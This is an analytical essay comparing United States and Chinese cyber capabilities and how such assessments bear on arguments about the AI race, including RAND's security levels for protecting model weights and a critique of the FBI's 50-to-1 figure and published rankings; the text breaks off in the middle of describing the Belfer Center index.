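# Assessments of United States and Chinese Cyber Strength in Arguments About the AI Race

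## What is being compared when states' cyber strength is compared

The United States and China both break into foreign computer systems and try to keep foreign intruders out of their own. Offensive cyber capability is a state's ability to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems that belong to others. Analysts disagree about which country has more of it. American officials say China runs the world's largest hacking programme, while some published rankings put the United States first.

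The disagreement matters for a separate debate about the race between the two countries to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A few companies, called frontier laboratories, train the strongest AI models, and the leading ones are American. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Some writers therefore argue that China will steal what the American laboratories build. Others argue that the United States could sabotage a Chinese project, or that each country could stop the other. All of these arguments rest partly on a claim about hacking, often simply that one country is better at it.

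### Espionage, pre-positioning and disruption

"Hacking" covers at least three activities. Cyber espionage means entering a system to copy information without damaging it. *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft 2021) gives two Chinese examples: the theft of secret data on the F-35 fighter jet, and the 2015 theft of sensitive records on millions of people with ties to the American government. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to be able to disrupt it later. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that gained and kept access to American critical infrastructure. Microsoft and American agencies exposed the group in May 2023, but in February 2024 the FBI and other agencies warned that it still had access. Disruption means taking down a network or stopping a machine from working.

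The three overlap because they begin with the same break-in. A defender who finds an intruder in a telephone network may not be able to tell what the intruder came for, and the intruder's employers may not have decided. Lin (2026), the head of the company Twenty Technologies, describes them as parts of one continuum in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a congressional commission. In Lin's account, a group that stays inside a network long enough learns who uses it, what depends on it and how engineers would restore it, which is useful for spying now and for disruption in a crisis. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) goes further and treats the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns together as proof that China has moved from espionage to the ability to cause "strategic-level cyber effects". Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group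 whose spying through telecommunications networks the American government disclosed in 2024. Access of that kind could be used for disruption, but its known use was spying.

The distinction between espionage and disruption matters for arguments about AI because a country's long record of one does not show that it can do the other. Copying a laboratory's model weights is espionage, while wrecking its training runs is disruption and would probably take months of pre-positioning.

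### Who does the hacking and who does the defending

China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, conducts most of the country's cyber espionage abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). The ministry exploits software flaws that others have reported to the Chinese government, and it often hires contractors. Some of these contractors hack partly on state orders and partly on their own initiative, then sell the data or the access to several Chinese agencies. Lin cites American criminal cases from 2025 against people linked to the firm i-Soon and to a group known as APT27. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also uses contractors, more often for domestic control and for pursuing critics abroad.

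The People's Liberation Army has its own hackers. On 19 April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and turned part of it into a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, the highest body in the Chinese armed forces. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello 2025) describes five regional bases that collect technical intelligence and a sixth that runs offensive operations along with electronic and psychological warfare. Before the reforms that began in 2016, each service and military region found software flaws and built tools on its own, and the military's hackers were known for "smash and grab" thefts and for moonlighting. Costello thinks that pooling the work has made them more disciplined and each operation cheaper. Costello relies on recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar open sources, and concedes that personnel numbers are hard to find.

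The American side is better documented. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber Command, established in 2010, carries out military operations in cyberspace. General Joshua Rudd heads both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), the command's main force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018, and the government authorised up to 14 more teams in 2022. The defence budget request for 2027 includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, $4.1 billion of it for Cyber Command. The command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), but its duties are both offensive and defensive, so this is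 not a count of attacks. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told senators that the force meets its readiness standards but is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

Within the United States, the FBI investigates intrusions, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the owners of telecommunications networks, dams, chemical plants and similar infrastructure protect them. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025. A letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) cites a March 2026 plan to hire more than 300 people. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the agency gave itself a year to review its services.

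None of these agencies runs the security of an ordinary private company. Cyber Command exchanges threat information with more than a hundred firms, but Rudd describes the exchange as voluntary. An AI laboratory may get warnings and advice from the government, but it is responsible for its own security.

### Four quantities in place of one

The question "who is stronger?" combines four things: American offence, American defence, Chinese offence and Chinese defence. Whether a break-in succeeds depends on one country's offence and the other's defence. The table below gives two imaginary countries invented scores out of ten for offence and defence, though nobody has a real unit for measuring either.

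| | Offence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 9 | 3 |
| **Country B** | 7 | 8 |

A country can rank first in offence and still be the easier victim. If country A scores 9 for offence and 3 for defence, and country B scores 7 for offence and 8 for defence, A's attacks on B will often fail, while B's attacks on A will usually succeed.

A state's offensive and defensive strength can differ for several reasons. Offence can be concentrated in a few agencies, while defence depends on every firm, hospital and waterworks in the country. Offence can also weaken defence, because a state that discovers a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed, can save it for attacks instead of telling the maker, which leaves its own citizens exposed. Skill at breaking into systems also does not guarantee safety from break-ins. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the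 research organisation RAND (2024), lists several American intelligence agencies among the bodies that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

Defence analysts call a comparison a net assessment when it sets each side's strengths against the other's weaknesses, instead of listing one side's assets. Many comparisons of cyber power do less than this. For example, the FBI has claimed that Chinese hackers would outnumber its own cyber staff by fifty to one. That ratio compares China's hackers with the staff of a single US agency, and leaves out the NSA and Cyber Command.

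Even a proper net assessment would be hard to carry out. Beecroft, replying to a ranking that placed the United States alone in the top tier, compares such rankings to the measurements of two boxers before a fight. They describe capability, but an assessment needs to measure effect. The effect of espionage depends on the value of what the spy learns, which outsiders rarely see, and much of what China collects seems to be for later use. The two governments also have different aims. China prefers operations that stay below the threshold of open confrontation, so a test based on American aims would miss much of what it does well. Beecroft offers this as a warning against complacency about China, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that China has pulled ahead.

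Counts of publicly known operations are also biased, because they depend partly on how well victims detect attacks and how willing they are to disclose them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

National scores matter even less for theft from an AI laboratory, which depends on the thief's offence and that laboratory's defence. Country A's 3 is an average over thousands of organisations, and a laboratory there might rate a 2 or a 9. B's hackers, rated 7, would steal the weights of a laboratory rated 2 but probably not those of one rated 9, and A's place in the world ranking would be the same in both cases. America's chance of sabotaging a Chinese project also depends on how well that project protects itself, regardless of how well China's hospitals and town halls are defended.

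### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

This narrower comparison at least has a common vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that should stop attacks of that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures below from RAND's original. The amounts of money and numbers of people are upper bounds for a single operation.

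| Attack class | Typical attacker | People | Duration | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Lone professional hacker | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State group, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Strongest states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

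Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against them takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and skill than syndicates, but they start with access. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most attacks of its class, but the definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The OC classes rate operations, not countries. The strongest states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a laboratory needs SL4 or SL5 security therefore depends on how highly a foreign government prioritizes stealing its models, which rankings of cyber power do not measure.

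RAND's estimates of what each class can do apply to a single operation, but the chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each operation had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, which real ones would not quite be, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A large programme of middling quality can therefore beat a target that would probably withstand any single attack. This is one reason why people who cite the size of China's programme and people who cite the sophistication of America's can be comparing different things.

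The scale has several weaknesses. The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5, the levels that include the United States and China. The feasibility estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic defences. The budgets can also be misleading, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays much less for its next operation than it cost to develop them.

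A laboratory can also protect different secrets at different levels. Weights are large files that can stay on a few guarded servers. The ideas behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and a single conversation can reveal them. Protecting these ideas at SL2 takes little more than good office practice. Protecting them at SL5 requires a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, isolated facilities and perhaps living quarters on site. A laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at SL2.

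### The bare form of the race argument

Race arguments that use a cyber premise differ a great deal in their conclusions, but most have the same skeleton:

1. One country's best AI models are ahead of the other's by some length of time, the lead.
2. One country can steal from the other's AI project, or sabotage it.
3. The theft or sabotage changes the lead by some amount, and some part of it survives.
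4. Given what survives, the government should adopt a certain policy, such as securing the laboratories, speeding up, slowing down or negotiating.

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) gives specifics for every step. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which the race ends in superhuman AI. In the scenario, the American lead is about six months (step 1). In early 2027 China steals the weights of the most advanced American model from a company that has only just reached SL3 (step 2). The theft sharply narrows the lead (step 3), and the American government then helps harden the company's security. Dean expects the move from SL3 to SL5 to take about twelve months (step 4). Chinese officials also fear that American cyberattacks will sabotage their own project, so they lock it down sooner.

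The second step needs a claim about a particular attacker and a particular target. "China has the biggest hacking programme" and "the United States has the best offence" are too general, because they could both be true whether the laboratory in question was easy or very hard to break into.

Writers often skip the arithmetic in the third step. If the follower is six months behind and copies the leader's newest weights, the gap between their best models closes that day. If it copies a three-month-old model, the lead falls to three months. Running a stolen model costs far less than making one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. But the thief does not get the victim's chips or staff, which largely decide who builds the next model first. Sabotage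 can lengthen or shorten the lead, depending on who does it and how long the damage takes to repair.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three alone. Someone who expects the weights to leak may conclude that the laboratories should stop and secure them before training stronger models. Someone else with the same estimate of Chinese hacking may conclude that the lead will be short regardless and that the United States should use it while it lasts. They disagree about how dangerous the models are and how much a few months' advantage is worth, and a better assessment of cyber strength would not resolve that disagreement.

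## The view that China is now equal to the United States or ahead

Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, argued in May 2026 that the United States can no longer consider itself unrivalled in cyberspace. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* makes the case under the headings of scale, sophistication, stealth and strategy. China trains and hires hackers in very large numbers. They have broken into American energy, transport and water systems, the Treasury, the National Guard and the systems that police use for wiretapping. They hide well enough that American officials cannot say with confidence which networks China could disrupt. The Chinese government has been building this capability for at least fifteen years, using its laws, universities and companies.

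This is a strong case even if American tools are individually better, since many attempts can make up for middling quality. But people who say that China has caught up mean different things. Some mean offence alone, some mean each country's whole hacking apparatus, and some mean that Chinese attackers now have the advantage over American defenders.

### The FBI's claim about size

Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, made the best-known statement about scale in a speech at the Reagan Library on 31 January 2022. He said that China's hacking programme was "bigger than those of every other major country combined", as The Washington Times (2022) reported. He repeated the claim that July at the London headquarters of MI5, the British security service. According to FCW's *FBI chief sounds off on China cyber threats*, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that Wray should "stop spreading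 lies".

In April 2023 Wray told a House subcommittee that even if all the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber the bureau's cyber personnel by at least 50 to 1. Fox News quotes this ratio alongside his earlier claim about size and his claim that China had stolen more American data than all other nations combined. A year later, in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, Wray (2024) repeated the claim about size and the ratio together, introducing them with "To quantify what we are up against".

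Wray did not give the two numbers behind the ratio or explain how the FBI had counted. "Chinese hackers" might mean only salaried officers of the spy ministry and the military, or it might include contractors, militia members and criminals who sometimes work for the state. Wray warned in his 2024 statement that there is often "no bright line" between state hacking and crime, so any count depends on where the FBI drew the line. The American count is also unclear, because Wray's sentence starts with agents and analysts and ends with "cyber personnel", which could include technical and support staff.

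The 2024 statement lists a total of 37,083 FBI positions in the budget request, including 13,623 special agents and 3,337 intelligence analysts. It does not specify how many of them worked on cyber cases, so the table calculates the ratio for three hypothetical sizes of the FBI's cyber staff. The last column adds the roughly 6,200 people in Cyber Command's main force in 2018 to the American side.

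| FBI cyber staff (assumed) | Chinese hackers at 50 to 1 | Ratio with Cyber Command added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25,000 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 12.2 to 1 |

Adding Cyber Command alone reduces the ratio to between 4 and 12 to 1, without counting anyone at the NSA, which does most of the American spying of this kind. The corrected ratios are rough, because some of Cyber Command's teams are defensive and "at least 50" is a minimum. But much of the original figure comes from counting only the FBI on the American side.

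The 50-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of offensive strength because the FBI's job is to investigate intrusions. It is closer to a measure of the FBI's caseload. The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Chairman Gallagher's Opening Remarks and Witness Testimony* (2024) lists Wray as a witness at a January 2024 House hearing on the Chinese cyber threat, alongside the heads of Cyber Command, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The ratio leaves out the staff of those three organizations.

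Wray was asking for more investigators, and a caseload makes sense in such a request. Warminsky's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'* reports that the FBI wanted 192 more cyber positions in a package worth $63.4 million. If the existing staff is assumed to be 1,000, those positions would have cut the ratio from 50 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Only 39 of the 192 were agents or analysts, and if they alone count, the ratio would have fallen to 48 to 1. National Review describes a budget hearing at which a congressman asked why the FBI wanted only $4.5 million more for counterintelligence but $14.1 million for zero-emission vehicles. Wray defended the counterintelligence budget and explained how badly Chinese hackers outnumbered the bureau's staff. In the 2024 statement, right after giving the ratio, Wray tells the committee that its decisions will determine what the FBI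 can do about the threat.

None of this makes the ratio false, but it does explain why Wray compared China's hackers with the FBI instead of with all American hackers. Retellings have since inflated the figure. Semafor's headline, *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*, replaces the FBI's cyber personnel with FBI agents in general, which would imply about 680,000 Chinese hackers.

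Wray's claim that China's programme is bigger than those of every other major nation combined does not have this denominator problem, and he first made it outside any budget hearing. Taken literally, it means that China's programme exceeds those of the NSA, Cyber Command, Russia, Britain, France and the rest put together, because the other major nations include the United States. Wray may have meant only the foreign programmes that the FBI defends against. "Bigger" could also refer to people, money or the number of operations, and the ranking could be different for each, since a Chinese contractor's employee probably costs much less than an American one. The claim is good evidence that the FBI, which sees many of the break-ins, considers the Chinese programme exceptionally large, but it does not establish the programme's actual size or quality.

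### Where the hackers and the software flaws come from

The way China recruits hackers and collects software flaws is better evidence of scale. Shah traces the supply of people to hacking contests, universities, practice networks and cyber militia units. In the usual contest, capture the flag, teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden text, in some versions while defending a system of their own. Practice networks, or ranges, imitate real ones so students can attack them legally. Research institutes develop new techniques and supply them to the state.

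Shah puts the scale of this pipeline in the "hundreds of thousands", which is probably the number of people it can draw on. The figure is not a count of working state hackers and cannot confirm Wray's ratio, because many who learn to hack at a university will spend their careers protecting banks or leave the field. Other countries also hold hacking contests, but Shah considers the Chinese system distinctive in how directly it supplies people to the spy ministry and the military.

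Many hackers work for the Chinese state through private companies. RIA's *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, describes extensive cooperation between Chinese firms and the government, revealed by leaked data. In the best-known leak, in February 2024, internal files of the contractor i-Soon appeared online, including staff chats and records of work for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In August 2025, thirteen countries attributed the Salt Typhoon spying to three Chinese technology companies working for the state. Shah describes the private market as thriving but chaotic, and considers the chaos an advantage because if the United States exposes or sanctions one company, others can take over its work faster than American agencies can disrupt them.

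Chinese companies also supply the state with software flaws. Under a rule in force since September 2021, companies that discover a flaw in their network products must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule partly protects consumers, because it also pushes companies to fix their products. But the state often learns of a flaw before a fix exists, when most users don't know about it. If the information reaches the spy ministry, its hackers can exploit the flaw until the maker issues a fix, and for longer against anyone who is slow to install it. American agencies have no comparable right to be told about flaws, and instead look for them themselves or buy them from specialist firms.

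It is hard to say how much the rule adds to China's offensive ability. Someone still has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack, and reported flaws tend to be usable only briefly because the maker already knows about them. A flaw that nobody else has found is more useful for an operation that must stay hidden for years. The rule therefore helps most with attacking many targets quickly, which China already does a lot.

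The detected use of zero-days by Chinese hackers fits this view. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in March 2026 that groups linked to China had doubled their use of zero-days in 2025 and remained the most prolific state-sponsored users of them, according to The Record's *China's cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. But a state that uses its zero-days sparingly, against a few carefully chosen targets, will look weak in such a count even if it has an excellent stock of them.

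Shah calls American procurement of these tools rigid by comparison. Pellegrino, writing for the site Red Hot Cyber, summarises a report that proposes accelerators for research into flaws, more money for hacking clubs and contests, simpler procurement, better protection for researchers, and a government centre that would deal directly with the sellers of attack tools. The proposals suggest that the United States has a smaller supply of people and slower purchasing. But Pellegrino describes the goal as helping the United States maintain its advantage in cyberspace. China could have the better supply system while the United States is still ahead.

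### The Dutch judgement, and the evidence of skill

The most direct official statement that China has caught up in offence comes from the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD). In its annual report of 21 April 2026, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025*, the service judged that China is now "probably" equal to the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

The MIVD bases this assessment mainly on the Chinese military's 2024 reorganisation, which brought together technical skills from different units. It says the change let Chinese hackers keep changing their tools and infrastructure in 2025 and respond flexibly to new opportunities. It expects China to combine hacking with other military operations more effectively. The agency also describes a large network of Chinese companies and research institutes with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. Chinese hackers use zero-days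 and quickly exploit flaws that others have made public.

In 2025 several parts of a single Chinese military unit were competing to find flaws in the same type of edge device, meaning a router, firewall or similar machine between an organisation's network and the internet. According to The Record, this detail had not appeared in public Western intelligence reports before. The competition complicates the idea that the reorganisation worked by pooling effort. Competing teams might find more flaws, or they might duplicate each other's work.

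In February 2024 the Netherlands revealed that Chinese hackers had entered a standalone network at its defence ministry through a flaw in FortiGate, a widely used brand of firewall. Investigators later found that the same campaign had infected at least 20,000 FortiGate systems worldwide, and the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) warned that the infections were hard to find and remove. The MIVD now thinks that defenders probably detect and stop only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests.

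The MIVD's stated reasons, though, are all about China, and its report does not specify which American capabilities it considered. The service works with allies and may have evidence it cannot publish, so the omission does not prove that the analysis is weak, but outsiders have to accept the conclusion largely on the service's authority. The low detection rate could reflect exceptionally stealthy Chinese hackers, poor Dutch defences, or both, and neither explanation would show whether American hackers are worse at hiding. Beijing disputes Dutch intelligence on China in general. MLex's *China slams Dutch security report as baseless, rejects espionage claims* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy, responding to a separate report by the Dutch civilian service, said that China was itself a victim of cyberattacks.

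The Dutch judgement is that China is probably equal to the United States. Shah leaves out "probably" when quoting it, and in the same sentence says that China "even outpaces" the United States in offence, which the judgement does not support.

Shah's own evidence of sophistication consists mostly of break-ins to the infrastructure, the Treasury, the wiretapping systems, and the American military sites overseas that Volt Typhoon entered. These are impressive targets, but some of the defenders were weak. Salt Typhoon's hackers picked out particular people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from a huge volume of stolen telephone data. Shah takes this as a sign that they used large language models, but an ordinary database search for known telephone numbers could do much of the same job. Shah also mentions suggestions that China built an AI system for finding software flaws years before the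 Americans had a comparable one, which would matter a great deal if true.

The argument from stealth is better because Shah describes methods whose value does not depend on one careless victim. Chinese hackers increasingly enter through edge devices, which often lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers. Once inside, they use the administrative tools already there, a practice called "living off the land", so there is little foreign software to detect. They also relay their traffic through covert networks, often made of hijacked routers and other devices, so that it seems to come from an ordinary address. Shah concedes that the methods are not remarkable individually, but thousands of Chinese hackers use them, which makes intrusions harder to notice and to trace back to China.

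This is a serious reason to think that China has carried out more operations than are known. The same reasoning applies to the United States. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had said to Xi Jinping, China's leader, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* cites the remark as an example of undermining American attempts at deterrence. Because the remark is a boast, it is poor evidence of what American hackers can do.

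### Strategy, and the case that American defence is the problem

Under a fourth heading, strategy, Shah argues that China's leaders decided what they wanted from cyberspace, identified the systems on which Western societies depend, and directed their institutions at the weaknesses in those systems. Shah cites the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for China to become a cyber superpower faster, and contrasts it with American "strategic ambiguity". Statecraft & Strategy traces the ambition back to the late 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese planners began to treat information technology as a foundation for modernising the country. By 2022 Xi was speaking of the technology's "unprecedentedly prominent role" in modern warfare.

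Long plans and clear speeches show commitment, which matters for work that can take years to produce results, but they are weaker evidence of the results themselves. Shah also warns against overestimating China, whose system has its own economic and political weaknesses, and points out that its recent emphasis on "technical resilience" amounts to admitting that its defences need work.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 after a year-long study group whose members had government, military and private-sector experience. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi write that the "sophistication, scale, and strategic alignment" of China's hacking apparatus rival those of its American counterpart. This claim of parity concerns the apparatus as a whole. The gap in the title refers to a separate problem, which is that China can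 threaten systems on which the United States depends, while the United States has neither adequate defences nor a credible way to deter an attack.

Their explanation is largely American neglect: insecure hardware and software, too little investment in modernising infrastructure, and unsteady government policy. The break-ins that Shah lists under sophistication may therefore partly reflect American carelessness rather than Chinese skill. The two arguments for parity are also less independent than they seem, because both count the same intrusions.

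Ferren and colleagues briefly criticise American offence, saying that operations against Chinese hackers have disrupted individual campaigns but done little to reduce China's overall capacity. This judgement covers only the use of offence to stop other hackers. A country could do that poorly and still be excellent at spying on foreign ministries or disabling an enemy's radar. Segal, in the accompanying article for the Council on Foreign Relations, also lists advantages that the United States keeps, including its technology companies, alliances and economic weight. The report puts the American lead in AI at only "months".

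Other writers who say that the United States is losing are also talking mainly about defence. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* says the country "has fallen behind" because it has failed to secure its hospitals, pipelines, power grid and telephone networks. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, published by Shah's think tank, CSIS, says the United States "has built a powerful offense but has dangerously neglected defense". On this view, the United States can be losing even if its ability to attack is no weaker than China's.

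The difference affects what the government should do. Hiring more American hackers and buying more zero-days might make sense if China has overtaken the United States in offence, but more offence will help only a little if the trouble is unpatched water systems. Ferren made a similar criticism in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, when the administration was preparing a national strategy centred on offensive operations. Ferren helped write the previous administration's strategy, so this is not a neutral view. But *The Cyber Gap* also supports some offence, calling for more operations against Chinese hackers to gain time while the country repairs its defences.

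### What American intelligence agencies have said

The American intelligence agencies have used strong language about China in their Annual Threat Assessment for years. In 2023 they called China the "broadest, most active, and persistent cyber espionage threat" to American government and private networks, as Fox News reported. In the 2025 edition they wrote that China had "formidable cyber capabilities" and had used them to compromise American infrastructure, but according to The Record they did not declare the two countries equal.

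Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the findings of the U.S. Intelligence Community's March report (2026) to Congress. She said that China and Russia "present the most persistent and active threats" in cyberspace, as quoted in *US Intel Warns*. This puts China level with Russia as a danger to American networks but does not compare either country with the United States. Estonia's RIA similarly called Chinese groups "likely the most capable anti-Western forces in the world" at complex operations, which compares them only with other anti-Western groups and so excludes the Americans.

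Critics found the 2026 document too mild. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticizes it for not naming Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. An article in The National Interest (2026) praised its general analysis of cyber threats but faulted it for hedging about specific ongoing operations. The document's foreword is also more confident than the think tanks. It says the United States has "world-leading assets, resources, and advantages" and includes the oceans on either side of the country among them, although oceans don't protect against hacking.

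However, the lack of a parity claim is weak evidence against parity. The agencies write the assessment to warn Congress about threats to the United States, mostly over the following year, not to evaluate their own hackers. They could publish much the same text whether they believed China had caught up or was still well behind.

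## The view that the United States still has the stronger offence

In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Emily Harding told a House subcommittee that American offensive capabilities are "strong, perhaps unmatched", but that American defences are "unacceptably weak" and the United States has failed to deter attacks. Harding directs the CSIS programme in which Shah is a senior fellow. The two agree about much else, but Shah thinks China has matched or overtaken the United States in offence.

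One argument for American superiority is that American companies make much of the software and hardware that China and other countries use. A country's spies probably find it easier to break into systems that its own engineers designed. The United States also shares intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance, and China has no comparable partners. American and Israeli hackers have wrecked machinery inside a guarded nuclear plant, and no publicly known Chinese operation has done anything similar.

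China's leaders also seem to have thought that they were behind. In CyberScoop, Shannon Vavra quotes a 2020 Pentagon report that says China "believes its cyber capabilities and cyber personnel lag behind the United States". The report is an American assessment of Chinese opinion, and it is six years old.

### The IISS ranking of 2021

The best-known ranking comes from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) compares 15 countries in seven categories: intelligence gathering through computer networks, offensive capability, official strategy, how the government organises and commands cyber forces, the security of the country's own networks, international influence on cyber issues, and what IISS calls "cyber empowerment and dependence". The last is roughly the strength of a country's digital economy and its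 reliance on foreign technology. The analysts drew on government documents, other open sources and interviews with experts. They judged each country qualitatively rather than calculating a score, and sorted the countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Requirement | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| One | World-leading strengths in all seven categories | United States |
| Two | World-leading strengths in some categories | Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia |
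| Three | Strengths or potential strengths in some categories, significant weaknesses in others | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

A single weak category is enough to keep a country out of the first tier, so China could have matched American offence in 2021 and still landed in the second. The main reasons IISS gave for China's place were not about offence. Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) quotes the finding that China's core defences "remain weak compared with those of the United States". South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace* adds that IISS considered Chinese intelligence analysis "less mature" and China's dependence on foreign suppliers of core internet technology a "large obstacle". Schaake, in *China's cyber security a decade behind the US, despite hype*, replied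 that weak security makes China vulnerable but does not change its capacity or willingness to break into other countries' systems.

IISS judged that American offensive cyber capability was "probably more developed than that of any other country", but that its full potential was "largely undemonstrated". HSToday's *U.S. Ranks as Most Cyber-Capable Nation With China Close Behind* reports that IISS credited the United States and its allies with the most sophisticated tools, able to have a "controlled, surgical effect" on critical networks even in a major war. But IISS also found that Russia and China had used their own tools more successfully, so the claim of American superiority is more about the quality of the tools than about results. IISS relied mostly on public information, as OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* points out, and public information is a poor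 guide to tools that nobody has seen in use.

IISS also forecast that the United States would stay ahead for at least ten years, because of the "likely durability of US digital-industrial superiority". Greg Austin, a senior fellow at IISS, told the South China Morning Post that the main reason for the American lead was the relative standing of the two digital economies. So the forecast was mainly about industry, and applies to hacking only if hacking strength follows from industrial strength. Russia is a reason to doubt that it does. Breaking Defense notes that Russia's economy was only slightly larger than Australia's in 2020, yet few people would rank Australian hackers alongside Russian ones.

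Some headlines turned the IISS study's forecast of how long the United States would stay ahead into a claim about how far behind China was. One was Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021). Being ten years behind would mean that China's capability in 2021 resembled American capability in 2011, but the United States could stay ahead for ten years with a gap of only one year throughout. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2021) presented the same study as a warning that China might catch up within a decade.

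Austin believed that press coverage had produced an "exaggerated" idea of China's strength. Slashdot's *China's Cyber Power At Least a Decade Behind the US, Study Finds*, which relays a report from Nikkei, quotes Austin as saying that "on every measure" China was worse than many other countries at developing cybersecurity skills. Shah, by contrast, considers the supply of trained people one of China's main advantages. Both could be right, because Shah emphasises the number of people and their direct route into state agencies, while Austin was describing defensive skills across the whole economy.

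### What has overtaken the ranking

Beecroft's reply, published in July 2021, also argued that the ranking used a Western idea of cyber power. Chinese strategists treat cyberspace as one part of a wider "information space", and the government's aims include controlling what its citizens read and say. Beecroft called the IISS study a valuable resource but expected the effects of Chinese cyber power to take at least the next decade to become clear, the same period for which IISS had forecast American leadership.

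IISS published a second volume in 2023 that assessed ten more countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and Singapore, and placed none of them in the first tier. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, one of the key findings was that the United States "remains the world leader in cyber". But IISS did not reassess China in that volume, so this finding carried over its 2021 judgement.

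The IISS ranking is too old to settle who is ahead now, though it may well have been right when IISS published it. It came out about two months before China's rule on reporting software flaws took effect, two years before Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon, and almost three years before the Chinese military dissolved the Strategic Support Force. The Dutch judgement that China has probably reached parity in offence came in April 2026.

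### The Belfer Center's index

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, used numerical measures to rank 30 countries by cyber power, and put the United States first and China second. The index covered eight objectives that a state might pursue: spying abroad, destroying an enemy's infrastructure, defending its own networks, watching people at home, controlling information, building up its technology industry, shaping international rules, and making money.

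The calculation has three steps. Voo and colleagues first put 29 indicators of capability on a common scale, using the formula (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest), so that the weakest country gets the bottom score and the strongest gets the top one. They then average the indicators that bear on each objective and multiply the result by a score for intent, which they derive from published strategies, official statements and known attacks. Finally they add up the eight results:

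score = sum, over the eight objectives, of (capability × intent)

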